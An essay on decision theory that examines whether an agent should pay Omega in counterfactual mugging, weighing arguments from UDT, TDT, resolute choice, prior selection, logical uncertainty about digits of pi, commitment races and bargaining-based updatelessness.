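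UDT's good results in the all-upside cases are therefore weak evidence for paying Omega, since a TDT agent who recomputes gets them too. UDT is simpler, however, because its followers pay both the driver and Omega by a single rule and don't have to work out which of their observations to recompute.

### Better results on average

The other familiar argument for paying is that payers end up richer. Greene gives the most careful defence of such arguments. He compares a decision theorist to a pharmacist who tests drugs by their effects without first proving from axioms that they ought to work. His test varies the theory an agent follows, not the act she performs, and the theorist works out from the description of the problem how well the followers of each theory do on average.

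A fair test of a decision theory requires that the agents have accurate beliefs and unlimited ability to calculate, and that nobody rewards or punishes them for following the theory itself. If a demon killed CDT's followers, Greene says, counting that against CDT would be like rejecting a flu treatment because someone had poisoned all the patients who took it. The same point refutes an argument, made in a discussion of *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* (2026), about a government that tortures everyone who believes in FDT. The reply there was that one can invent such a world for any theory.

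Greene doesn't discuss counterfactual mugging, but it seems to meet his conditions, because Omega cares only about whether the agent would pay. If 1,000 payers and 1,000 refusers face Omega, and the coin lands tails for half of each group, the payers collect $5,000,000 and hand over $50,000, for a net gain of $4,950,000, while the refusers get nothing. Among only the people whom Omega asks for money, the 500 payers have lost a total of $50,000 and the 500 refusers have lost nothing.

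To choose between these experiments, we must first decide who the subjects are, and the two sides of the debate over counterfactual mugging already disagree about that. Greene starts his experiment when an agent can adopt a theory, normally before the toss, which favours counting everyone. He also says to hold constant whatever the theory can't influence, which includes the coin. The coin is held constant if both groups get the same mix of heads and tails, in which case the payers win, but also if everyone gets tails, in which case they lose. Newcomb's problem doesn't raise this difficulty, because an agent's theory does influence the prediction.

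According to the wiki entry, Nesov saw that the LessWrong slogan "Rationalists should win" could be taken as advice to refuse to pay. Schwarz makes a similar point about FDT. Success can be measured by how well agents do in the problems they actually face, however those problems arose, or by a measure that also counts how their dispositions affect which problems they face. He thinks the first measure is the better test of a theory, but says he can't prove it.

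MacAskill considers a remark by Yudkowsky and Soares that anyone would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT. He says that what a parent should hope for depends on what the parent knows. A mother who doesn't know how Omega's coin will land should hope that her daughter would pay, but one who knows that it will land tails should hope that she would refuse. So the average shows which disposition to want before the toss, which nobody disputed, but not what someone should do after seeing tails.

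### A theory that its followers would replace

A better argument for paying rests on the TDT agent's own standards. Before the toss, she would replace her decision procedure with one that pays. Demski writes in *Understanding Trust* that if a theory recommends switching to a different theory, "then it is in some sense inconsistent".

Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, calls a decision rule self-recommending if the strategies its followers would carry out are among the best by the rule's own standard. He excuses a rule for failing this test if the agent expects to forget something she knows, to want different things later, or to break the rule. An alcoholic, for example, might enjoy an evening at the bar without drinking but know that she would drink. None of these excuses applies to a TDT agent in counterfactual mugging. She will forget nothing, she will still want money,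 and she will follow TDT exactly, yet she would prefer to follow a different rule.

LessWrong's entry *Updateless decision theory* describes CDT and EDT as dynamically inconsistent about counterfactual mugging, since their followers refuse to pay when asked but would have agreed to beforehand. It introduces dynamic inconsistency with people who snooze their alarms. The comparison is unfair to someone who refuses Omega, because she has learned something relevant since the time she would have agreed, while the snoozer has learned nothing relevant since setting the alarm. Ordinarily we want our better-informed selves to decide. We make an exception here only because Omega bases its payments on a prediction of what the better-informed self would do.

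Another defence is to blame the agent's circumstances. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne used it in 2004 for a case called Satan's Apple. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time, all within two minutes. The first piece is worth ½ to her, the second ¼, and so on. If she accepts infinitely many, God expels her from Eden, which is worth −10 to her. Each piece is worth taking whatever she does about the others, so she takes them all and ends up with −9. If she could bind herself to stop after some finite number, she would do very well. They conclude that her decision theory is sound and that Satan is exploiting her inability to bind herself.

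Meacham generalizes this into the Binding Principle, which holds that a counterintuitive result doesn't count against a theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves. Under this principle, TDT's result in counterfactual mugging wouldn't count against it, at least for agents who could otherwise have acted before the toss. A TDT agent who can bind herself in time will bind herself to pay, and she gets $0 only if she can't. But Meacham rejects the principle. He thinks it fails for much the same reasons as an earlier principle about mixed acts, in which an agent leaves her choice to chance.

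He also considers agents who can't benefit from binding themselves. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem acted before a CDT agent was born, nothing she does can influence the prediction, so she takes both boxes even if she can bind herself. A TDT agent who has always known that the coin landed tails is in a similar position, because she would decline to bind herself to pay. But a remark Meacham makes about EDT suggests that her choice needs less defence than the CDT agent's. The question "why ain'cha rich?" is a problem for the followers of a theory only if they can see in advance that some other choice would make them richer, but don't make it. The TDT agent always knew how the coin landed, so she never expected to gain by paying.

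The argument from replacement is therefore strong against an agent who once gave heads a probability of one half, but weak against one who never did. Nesov's agent is somewhere between the two, because she hears of the game only after the toss but could have resolved years ago to pay in any game like it.

Even where the argument has force, it may apply to agents rather than acts. MacAskill suggests judging acts, dispositions and rules separately, each by its expected utility. On the causal version of this view, defecting can be the right act in a prisoner's dilemma even though it is better to be a person who cooperates. Similarly, on this view, an agent in Omega's game should want in advance to be someone who pays, but paying is still irrational when the time comes. TDT's followers would then have a good reason to replace the theory, but this wouldn't show that TDT is wrong about whether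 to pay.

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that this fails for counterfactual mugging with a deterministic coin. Once the agent knows that the coin landed tails, the heads branch no longer counts when evaluating either dispositions or acts. That is true, but the same problem arises in Newcomb's problem, where a disposition to take one box is useless by CDT's standards once Omega has filled the boxes. MacAskill's view therefore has to assess a disposition at a time when having it can still do some good.

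The same post proposes a compromise in which we make a "great commitment" now to do whatever we would have wanted to commit ourselves to, and then keep to it out of loyalty to our past selves. Someone who has made this commitment can admit that paying Omega is irrational and still pay. This makes the behaviour easier to understand, but accepting it means granting the refusing side's claim that the act itself is a mistake by the standard of expected utility. The author doesn't ultimately accept this framing.

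One can also doubt that losses over time show irrationality. Easwaran and Stern, in *Diachronic and Interpersonal Coherence*, discuss the claim that a person's degrees of belief must fit together over time because she suffers if they don't. The philosopher David Christensen pointed out that groups suffer in the same way when their members' beliefs don't fit together, yet disagreeing with someone else isn't generally irrational. Easwaran and Stern agree that there is no general requirement of coherence over time, though they find one in particular cases. They are writing about belief, and the agent who refuses Omega has revised her beliefs correctly, but a defender of refusal could make a similar argument about her choices. The agent before the toss and the agent after it want different things done, and together they do worse than they could, but it doesn't follow that either chose badly.

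### Resolutions, real and imaginary

Edward McClennen's 1990 theory of resolute choice gives past decisions more weight than this. As Greene describes it, a resolute chooser who sees that a plan has the highest expected utility resolves to follow it, and later carries it out because it was the best plan when she made the resolution. If she hears of Omega's game in the morning and resolves to pay, she pays when the coin lands tails.

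Resolute choice requires more than willpower. Meacham points out that an agent who obeys standard decision theory at every step gains nothing from the ability to stick to plans, since she can't carry out a plan that the theory will later forbid. A resolute chooser has to give her resolution priority over the later calculation, and she has to have made that resolution beforehand. Without one, resolute choice recommends the same act as CDT. McClennen's theory, which predates Nesov's game by nearly two decades, therefore doesn't recommend paying in it, because the agent hears of the game too late to form a plan. Greene makes the same criticism about Newcomb's problem, where the player usually learns of the prediction only when she has to choose.

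Under Meacham's own proposal, cohesive decision theory, the agent need not have actually made a resolution. She asks which strategy, covering every decision problem she might face, she would have chosen from her initial credences, before she had any evidence, and then follows it. The theory is close to UDT but has no computation nodes or world-programs. She pays if she initially assigns heads a probability of one half and treats her strategy as evidence about Omega's prediction.

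If the agent evaluates strategies causally, it is less clear whether she should pay. Greene considers a Newcomb prediction made at noon on 1 July 2017. An agent with no evidence doesn't know whether she exists before or after that moment, and a one-boxing strategy can cause the box to be full only if she exists before it. In counterfactual mugging, let m be the probability that her strategy comes early enough to influence Omega. Paying costs $50 on average and brings in 0.5 × m × $10,000, so she should pay if m is above 0.01. Greene doubts that anyone can specify such initial probabilities. He suggests that FDT might avoid the problem, since its followers ask what depends on the output of their decision function, whatever the date.

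### Four reasons for paying

Defenders of paying often switch between reasons that support different conclusions. In *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT*, Stastny (2023) identifies four reasons that could persuade someone who isn't already a UDT agent to act like one, and examines how much each of them justifies.

An agent may have committed herself earlier, even without foreseeing the game, because she can make a general commitment to do whatever she would have wanted to commit herself to. But the commitment gives her no reason to pay if she already knew she had lost the toss when she made it. What it requires also depends on the decision theory she used when she made it. If Omega made its prediction before she committed herself and approached her afterwards, an agent who used CDT refuses, because her commitment can't have caused the prediction, while one who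 used EDT may pay, because her commitment is evidence of what Omega predicted.

She may instead care about what happens in the heads branch, perhaps because she thinks it exists. If she follows EDT or TDT, she then has a reason to pay even if she has made no commitment. But if the "coin" is the trillionth digit of pi and she knows that it is even, there is no possible world in which it is odd, and Stastny considers it nonsensical to care about an impossible one. A commenter on the post suggests that the agent who knows the digit might still honour a bargain with a hypothetical agent who doesn't know it and therefore has to take both possibilities seriously. It is hard to see what the agent who knows would get in return.

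She may also suspect that she is Omega's simulation. Stastny calls this line of reasoning "pretty hairy". Simulating a powerful mind in full takes a lot of computation, and a rougher simulation that takes less may give different answers. Omega could also simulate an agent who reasons exactly as she does but wants something else, such as staplers instead of paperclips, and then neither would care about benefiting the other. Some ways of assigning probabilities to being one observer or another also expose CDT or EDT agents to Dutch books, sets of bets that are certain to lose money overall.

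Finally, she may adopt UDT because she has rejected all the alternatives. Stastny thinks that most of the support for UDT comes from this reason, and especially from distrust of the reasoning about observers that updating theories rely on.

| Reason for paying | Available to a CDT agent? | Works if she first hears of the game after losing the toss? | Works for a digit of pi she has always known? |
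|---|---|---|---|
| She committed herself earlier | Yes | Yes, if her commitment was general and came before the toss | No |
| She cares about the heads branch | No | Yes, if she thinks it may exist | Only if she cares about impossible worlds |
| She may be a simulation | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| She has rejected the other theories | Only by giving up CDT | Yes | Disputed |

Nesov's agent doesn't care about other branches and is dealing with an Omega who never lies, so she can't cite the heads branch or the chance that she is a simulation as a reason to pay. If she made a general commitment before the toss, she has a reason to pay. If she made none, accepts TDT and takes the story exactly as Nesov tells it, refusing is a mistake by the standards she held before she knew how the coin had landed, but not by those she holds when she chooses. She has a reason to return to the earlier standards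 only if she has already given up updating. Even then, Stastny notes, she has to choose a prior and decide whether to ignore mathematical facts as well as coin tosses.

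## The choice of the prior from which policies are judged

A UDT agent pays Omega because she still gives heads a probability of one half after learning that the coin landed tails. In Nesov's story the one half looks inevitable, because the coin is fair and she hears of it only after the toss. With most uncertainty, though, people form an opinion, study the matter and change their minds several times before they learn the answer. Any of the probabilities they held along the way could serve as the prior.

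### Where the one half comes from

The LessWrong user MBlume (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability*, assumes that the agent should hand over what Omega requests and asks which probability she should use. An urn holds one marble, red or blue, and Omega looks at it. If it is blue, Omega asks her for 1,000 units of utility. If it is red, Omega gives her 1,000 units if she would have handed over 1,000 on blue. Because the gain and the loss are equal, the policy of handing over is worthwhile only if red is more likely than blue. She has spent years investigating the marble, and her estimate has gone up and down. Without her knowledge, other people have been running a prediction market on its colour, in which the price of a bet serves as a probability. Omega shows her a chart of the prices.

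MBlume gives no figures, so suppose these:

| Whose estimate, and when | Probability of red | Value of the policy of handing over |
|---|---|---|
| Hers, before she studied the marble | 70% | +400 |
| Hers, ten years ago | 55% | +100 |
| Hers, this morning | 40% | −200 |
| The market's, this morning | 30% | −400 |
| Hers, after Omega says "blue" | 0% | −1,000 |

One commenter thought she should obviously use her current beliefs, since they already take account of everyone's past estimates. But she now knows that the marble is blue, so using her current beliefs means updating and refusing. Nesov replied to another reader that we normally want the probability of an event given all the facts that led us to ask about it. Here we want its probability given only that the coin was tossed, which he called an "utterly alien question". He admitted that it is tricky to say which information counts.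 He also noted that the same question arises in law as hindsight bias, as when jurors who know that an accident happened must judge how likely it looked beforehand.

Dai's procedure narrows the choice, but the answer depends on how Omega makes its prediction. Suppose that when the marble is red, Omega works out what she would do if she had all her actual evidence and then heard "blue". In the cases where she has this evidence, handing over then gains her 1,000 units if the marble is red and loses her 1,000 if it is blue. So she should use everything she knew this morning and the market prices, and leave out only Omega's announcement. On the figures above, she presumably refuses.

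Omega might instead work out the whole life she would have led with a blue marble in the urn, including the different evidence she would have found. She would then face Omega's request with the same evidence whether the marble is really blue or Omega is only imagining that it is. She can't use her evidence to tell these cases apart, so she has to go back to 70% and hand over the 1,000 units, even if 70% was a bad first guess and she has studied the question at length since.

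### Offers that nobody made

A first guess also has to cover offers she may never receive. No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would refuse Omega, shows how much this matters. The LessWrong writer who invented No-mega imagined a magic box with a number p on it. When the agent opens it, No-mega comes out with probability p, and otherwise Omega comes out and tosses its coin. No-mega asks for nothing, so her only real choice is what to do if Omega asks for $100:

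- Pay Omega: (1 − p) × $4,950
- Refuse Omega: p × $10,000

As before, paying is better only if p is below about 0.33. If p is 0.5, paying is worth $2,475 and refusing is worth $5,000. She opens the box, Omega comes out, and the coin lands tails. She can see that she hasn't met No-mega, but a UDT agent doesn't update on that either, so she refuses. A TDT agent would also refuse, but for a different reason. If p had been 0.2, paying would have been worth $3,960 and refusing $2,000, so she would have paid, even though Omega, the coin and the sums are the same.

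Outside the thought experiment, nobody tells her p. She should pay if she thinks No-mega is less than 0.495 times as likely as Omega. Only this ratio matters, so dismissing both characters as wildly improbable doesn't help. She also isn't allowed to use the observation that Omega is standing in front of her as evidence that Omega is more likely.

Experience will not correct her here, although it did when she was drawing balls from an urn. No-mega rewards her for what she would do if she met Omega and had never met No-mega, so a lifetime without any sign of No-mega is part of the situation in which refusing earns the reward. An updating agent who began with a silly belief in No-mega would eventually drop it, but a UDT agent would go on refusing Omega because of it. The usual verdict that UDT agents pay therefore assumes a prior that includes a fair coin and no competing offers of this sort.

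### A digit of pi instead of a coin

Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, replaced the coin with the 10,000th decimal digit of pi. An even digit counts as tails and an odd one as heads, so Omega says that the digit is 8 and asks for $100. Someone who hasn't worked out the digit should think odd and even equally likely, so the policy of paying is worth $4,950, as it was with the coin.

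But the coin could at least have landed heads, or so it seems. The 10,000th digit of pi could not have been odd, and an agent with a decent computer can prove it. If she pays, she gives up $100 for the sake of a case that contradicts arithmetic. Nesov thought the contrast between coins and digits rested on a false intuition. His original coin was deterministic too, and in both cases "could" describes what the agent doesn't yet know. (Unlike in Drescher's example, nobody suggests that her choice affects the digit.)

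Omega's prediction is harder to define. If the game uses the next digit, which is 5, Omega has to find out what she would have done if it were even. Omega could run a copy of her and tell the copy that the digit is even. But suppose she always checks the digit and pays only if it is odd. The copy finds that it is odd and pays, so she gets $10,000. In the game with the 10,000th digit, she checks, finds that it is even and keeps her $100. She gets the reward when there is one and never loses anything, so updating on her own calculation beats paying.

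To prevent this, Nesov has Omega find the step in her code that works out whether the digit is odd, replace the result with "even", and run the altered program. The program refuses, so she gets nothing.

A commenter asked whether Nesov would also pay if Omega used the number 0 instead of a digit of pi, and how Omega would work out what happens when 0 is odd. Nesov answered that this surgery would be much harder but not different in principle. Everything she knows about the 10,000th digit comes from one procedure, so Omega can change its result and leave the rest of her alone, whereas the evenness of small numbers affects almost everything she knows about arithmetic. The commenter later concluded that there is no objective answer to what she would do if a digit of pi were different, let alone if 1 were even, because the answer depends on the details of Omega's code. The commenter argued that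 an agent who knew those details would rewrite herself so that the surgery gave a profitable result, and so no decision procedure is reflectively consistent if problems like this count.

That seems to me the most damaging objection, because reflective consistency was one of the main reasons for giving up updating. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Should logical probabilities be updateless too* raises a related objection. If the digit is odd, it makes no sense to ask what she would have done after verifying that it was even, because checking would have shown that it was odd. One can ask what she would have done if her check had malfunctioned, but then she has to doubt her own reasoning.

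Dai accepted the doubt in a comment to Nesov. If Omega alters and runs the agent's code, she can't tell whether her calculation came out even because the digit is even or because Omega tampered with her. She should then act as if she didn't know whether the digit is even, and pay. This argument fails if Omega predicts her without running anything, as does the argument that she may be a simulation.

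### How much mathematics to ignore

The better argument for paying doesn't depend on Omega's methods. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) describes a weak agent who has to write a strong one. The weak agent can't calculate the digit, so she assigns each answer a probability of one half and writes a successor that will pay. The successor finds the digit as obvious as 1 = 1, but if it refuses to pay for that reason, it does what its maker would have wanted to prevent.

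The notes suggest that the successor should inherit a "logical prior" from makers who couldn't do the calculation, and should behave as if certain things were still unknown. It would pay in a counterfactual mugging over a digit of pi, but if offered an ordinary bet on the same digit, it would calculate the digit and bet accordingly. These choices are less inconsistent than they sound, because the payoff of an ordinary bet doesn't depend on what the successor would have done if the digit were different.

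It is unclear how much mathematical knowledge the prior should leave out. An agent who ignored all mathematics couldn't work out that $4,950 is more than nothing, so she has to keep some. Suppose Omega uses the second decimal digit of pi, which is 4. Few people would pay $100 for the sake of a case in which pi begins 3.15. Yet they didn't know this digit as small children, and a newly built machine doesn't know it before it has calculated anything, so neither can refuse on the grounds of having always known it. Using the maker's knowledge as the standard would settle what the prior includes, but the result would depend, oddly, on the maker's equipment. A maker with a pocket calculator and a maker with a supercomputer would pass on different priors, and their successors could give Omega different answers about the same digit.

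### Second thoughts about UDT

By September 2023 Dai himself was unsure whether UDT was on the right track. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai (2023) recalled that UDT at first looked like a clear advance because it seemed to solve several problems at once. Since then, nobody had made the obvious way of ignoring mathematical facts work. He also listed selfishness as a problem, because UDT assumes that an agent's preferences are about how whole worlds go, while people seem to care specially about *themselves*. In another of his puzzles, a population of mostly TDT or UDT agents includes a few CDT agents. If nobody can tell who is who, and they meet in random pairs to play a single prisoner's dilemma, the CDT agents do best and so have no reason to convert.

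In the comments, the researcher Vanessa Kosoy said it seemed clear to her that the prior is subjective. An agent will tend to do well in the universes its prior makes likely, and no prior is best in every universe. Dai had said that he would find such an answer unsatisfying. Kosoy may well be right, but a subjective prior is a bigger problem for UDT agents than for others. Updating agents who start with different priors will often come to agree as evidence accumulates, whereas UDT agents can disagree about Omega forever because they never update the prior weights on which they differ.

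The disagreement matters most when such agents deal with each other. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for one another, and each can swerve or "dare" by driving on. A driver who swerves whenever the other dares gives the other a reason to dare. A driver who is known to dare whatever happens may make the other swerve, but if both have adopted this policy, they crash. Each driver therefore has a reason to commit early, before learning anything that might make them back down. People call this a commitment race.

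Soto (2024) argues in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* that giving up updating doesn't remove this problem. Yudkowsky objected in the comments that he didn't recognise the theory in its description of agents as afraid of information. In his view, an updateless agent learns by reacting to news as her past self would have wanted, so she never needs to remain ignorant. Soto agreed that such an agent can learn, but argued that she must decide in advance which of her acts will depend on which information. Making them depend on more information lets her respond better to the other driver, but may also let him exploit her. No rule can determine how much information to use independently of what she already believes, so agents with different priors will choose differently and may crash.

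### Revising the prior when a new possibility comes to mind

A natural response is to update on some things but not others. LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness* page, last edited in May 2026, describes the aim as allowing some changes in the agent's probabilities without fully updating on evidence. It lists only three posts, the latest from November 2025.

*Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) describes an agent who revises her prior when she thinks of a possibility that had never occurred to her. In the paper's example, Alice plays Chicken against someone who predicts her policy and acts first. She gets 0 if he swerves and she dares, −1 if he dares and she swerves, and −10 if both dare and crash. She adopts a policy of always daring because she expects him to predict it and swerve. He dares, and only then does she realize that he might be crazy, meaning that he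 dares whatever her policy is.

A closed-minded agent ignores the possibility that the opponent is crazy and drives on. An ordinary updating agent concludes that the opponent has already dared, and swerves to avoid losing 10. Alice instead asks what probability c of a crazy opponent she should have started with if she had thought of it. Always daring is worth −10c, and swerving when the opponent dares is worth −1, so she swerves if c is above 0.1. If she settles on 0.05, she drives on, even though a sane opponent would have swerved and she is now almost certain to crash.

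An agent that is open to new ideas can be exploited. If Alice would settle on a c above 0.1, a sane opponent can dare to make her think of crazy opponents, and she will swerve. She then gets −1, where a stubborn agent would have got 0. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always both avoid this and follow the policy that is best by the revised prior. They prefer to follow that policy and accept that others will sometimes exploit it.

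Macé and colleagues don't discuss counterfactual mugging, but their rule seems to favour paying. Nesov's agent first thinks of the game when Omega describes it, and she should have started with a probability of one half for heads. If somebody then tells her about No-mega, she has to find a prior for that as well, and she may change her mind. Macé and colleagues leave open how to set these priors. They also set aside uncertainty about mathematics, so they give no answer about the digit of pi.

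In another of the three posts, Omega comes back every week, asks for another $100, and explains each time that it is still using the same coin. A UDT agent who pays once pays every week for the rest of her life. One option discussed in the post is to let her update on each fact after a delay, so that she pays for a while and then stops. But before the toss she would have wanted her later self to keep paying, so the delay brings back the inconsistency that giving up updating was meant to prevent.

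### Updating on calculations but not on observations

A commenter on Soto's post suggests that the agent update on everything she calculates and on nothing she observes. The attraction is that she never has a reason to avoid thinking clearly. She pays when Omega tells her that a coin landed tails, since that is an observation, but refuses when the mugging depends on a digit of pi that she has already worked out. The commenter admits that she does badly in a world full of muggings over digits of pi, but doubts that they are common and thinks that she could sometimes make up for it by building another agent that pays.

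Soto replied that he doubted, following the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, that there is a sharp line between learning by calculation and learning by observation. He also feared that other agents would not give up the advantages of ignoring what they calculate, and could exploit an agent who did. The commenter answered the first point by drawing the line at the boundary of the agent, so that whatever she works out internally counts as calculation.

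This makes the line clear enough, but it has a strange result. When Omega tells her that the 10,000th digit is even, she has only observed Omega's words, so she still gives probability one half to its being odd and is ready to pay. If she checks the digit herself, she will refuse. If Omega predicts by Nesov's surgery, a policy of paying without checking is worth $4,950 to her and checking is worth nothing, so in this case she does have a reason not to think.

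### Bargaining between hypotheses

The proposal of November 2025 is Demski's *Geometric UDT*. His example is a machine that has to learn what humans value. Its makers think that this is either rainbows or puppies, with equal probability, and the machine will see which within seconds. Filling a world with rainbows is worth 100 if humans value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. If humans care only about their own world, the best policy by the prior is to make whatever they turn out to value, which is worth 95 on average. But suppose they care just as much about what the machine *would have made* if they had valued the other thing:

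| Policy | If humans value rainbows | If humans value puppies | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always make rainbows | 200 | 0 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 0 | 180 | 90 |
| Make whatever humans value | 100 | 90 | 95 |

A UDT machine makes rainbows even after it has seen that humans want puppies. One commenter thought this was the right answer, given the assumptions. Demski agreed that it would be right if the even odds described what humans want, but not if they described our ignorance of what humans want.

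He proposes to treat the hypotheses as parties to a bargain. If they can't agree, the machine does what an updating agent would do. Otherwise it follows the policy that maximises the product of their gains over that fallback, which is John Nash's solution to bargaining problems. No hypothesis should end up worse off than if the machine had updated. In the example there is nothing to trade, since making more rainbows means making fewer puppies, so the machine makes whatever humans turn out to value. In other cases both sides can gain. The result is still UDT, but it replaces the agent's honest prior with one Demski calls "fair".

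Demski doesn't apply this bargaining approach to counterfactual mugging, where the answer depends on how the parties are defined. If heads and tails are separate parties, the fallback is to refuse, which gives each of them nothing. Paying would gain heads $10,000 and cost tails $100, and heads has nothing to offer tails in return, so they make no deal and the agent refuses. If a single hypothesis covers the whole game, its expected gain from paying is $4,950, so the agent pays. He suggests weighting the parties by their probabilities to make the result less sensitive to how they are divided, but tails still loses $100 however little weight it has.

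The outcome also depends on the fallback, which is what each side gets if there is no deal. An earlier sketch of the bargaining idea gives the agent $500 and has Omega ask for payment up to five times about one coin. Both sides end with no money if there is no deal, and the agent maximises the product of what she would have on heads and on tails. Paying twice leaves her with $20,500 on heads and $300 on tails, which gives a slightly larger product than paying three times, so she pays twice and then stops.
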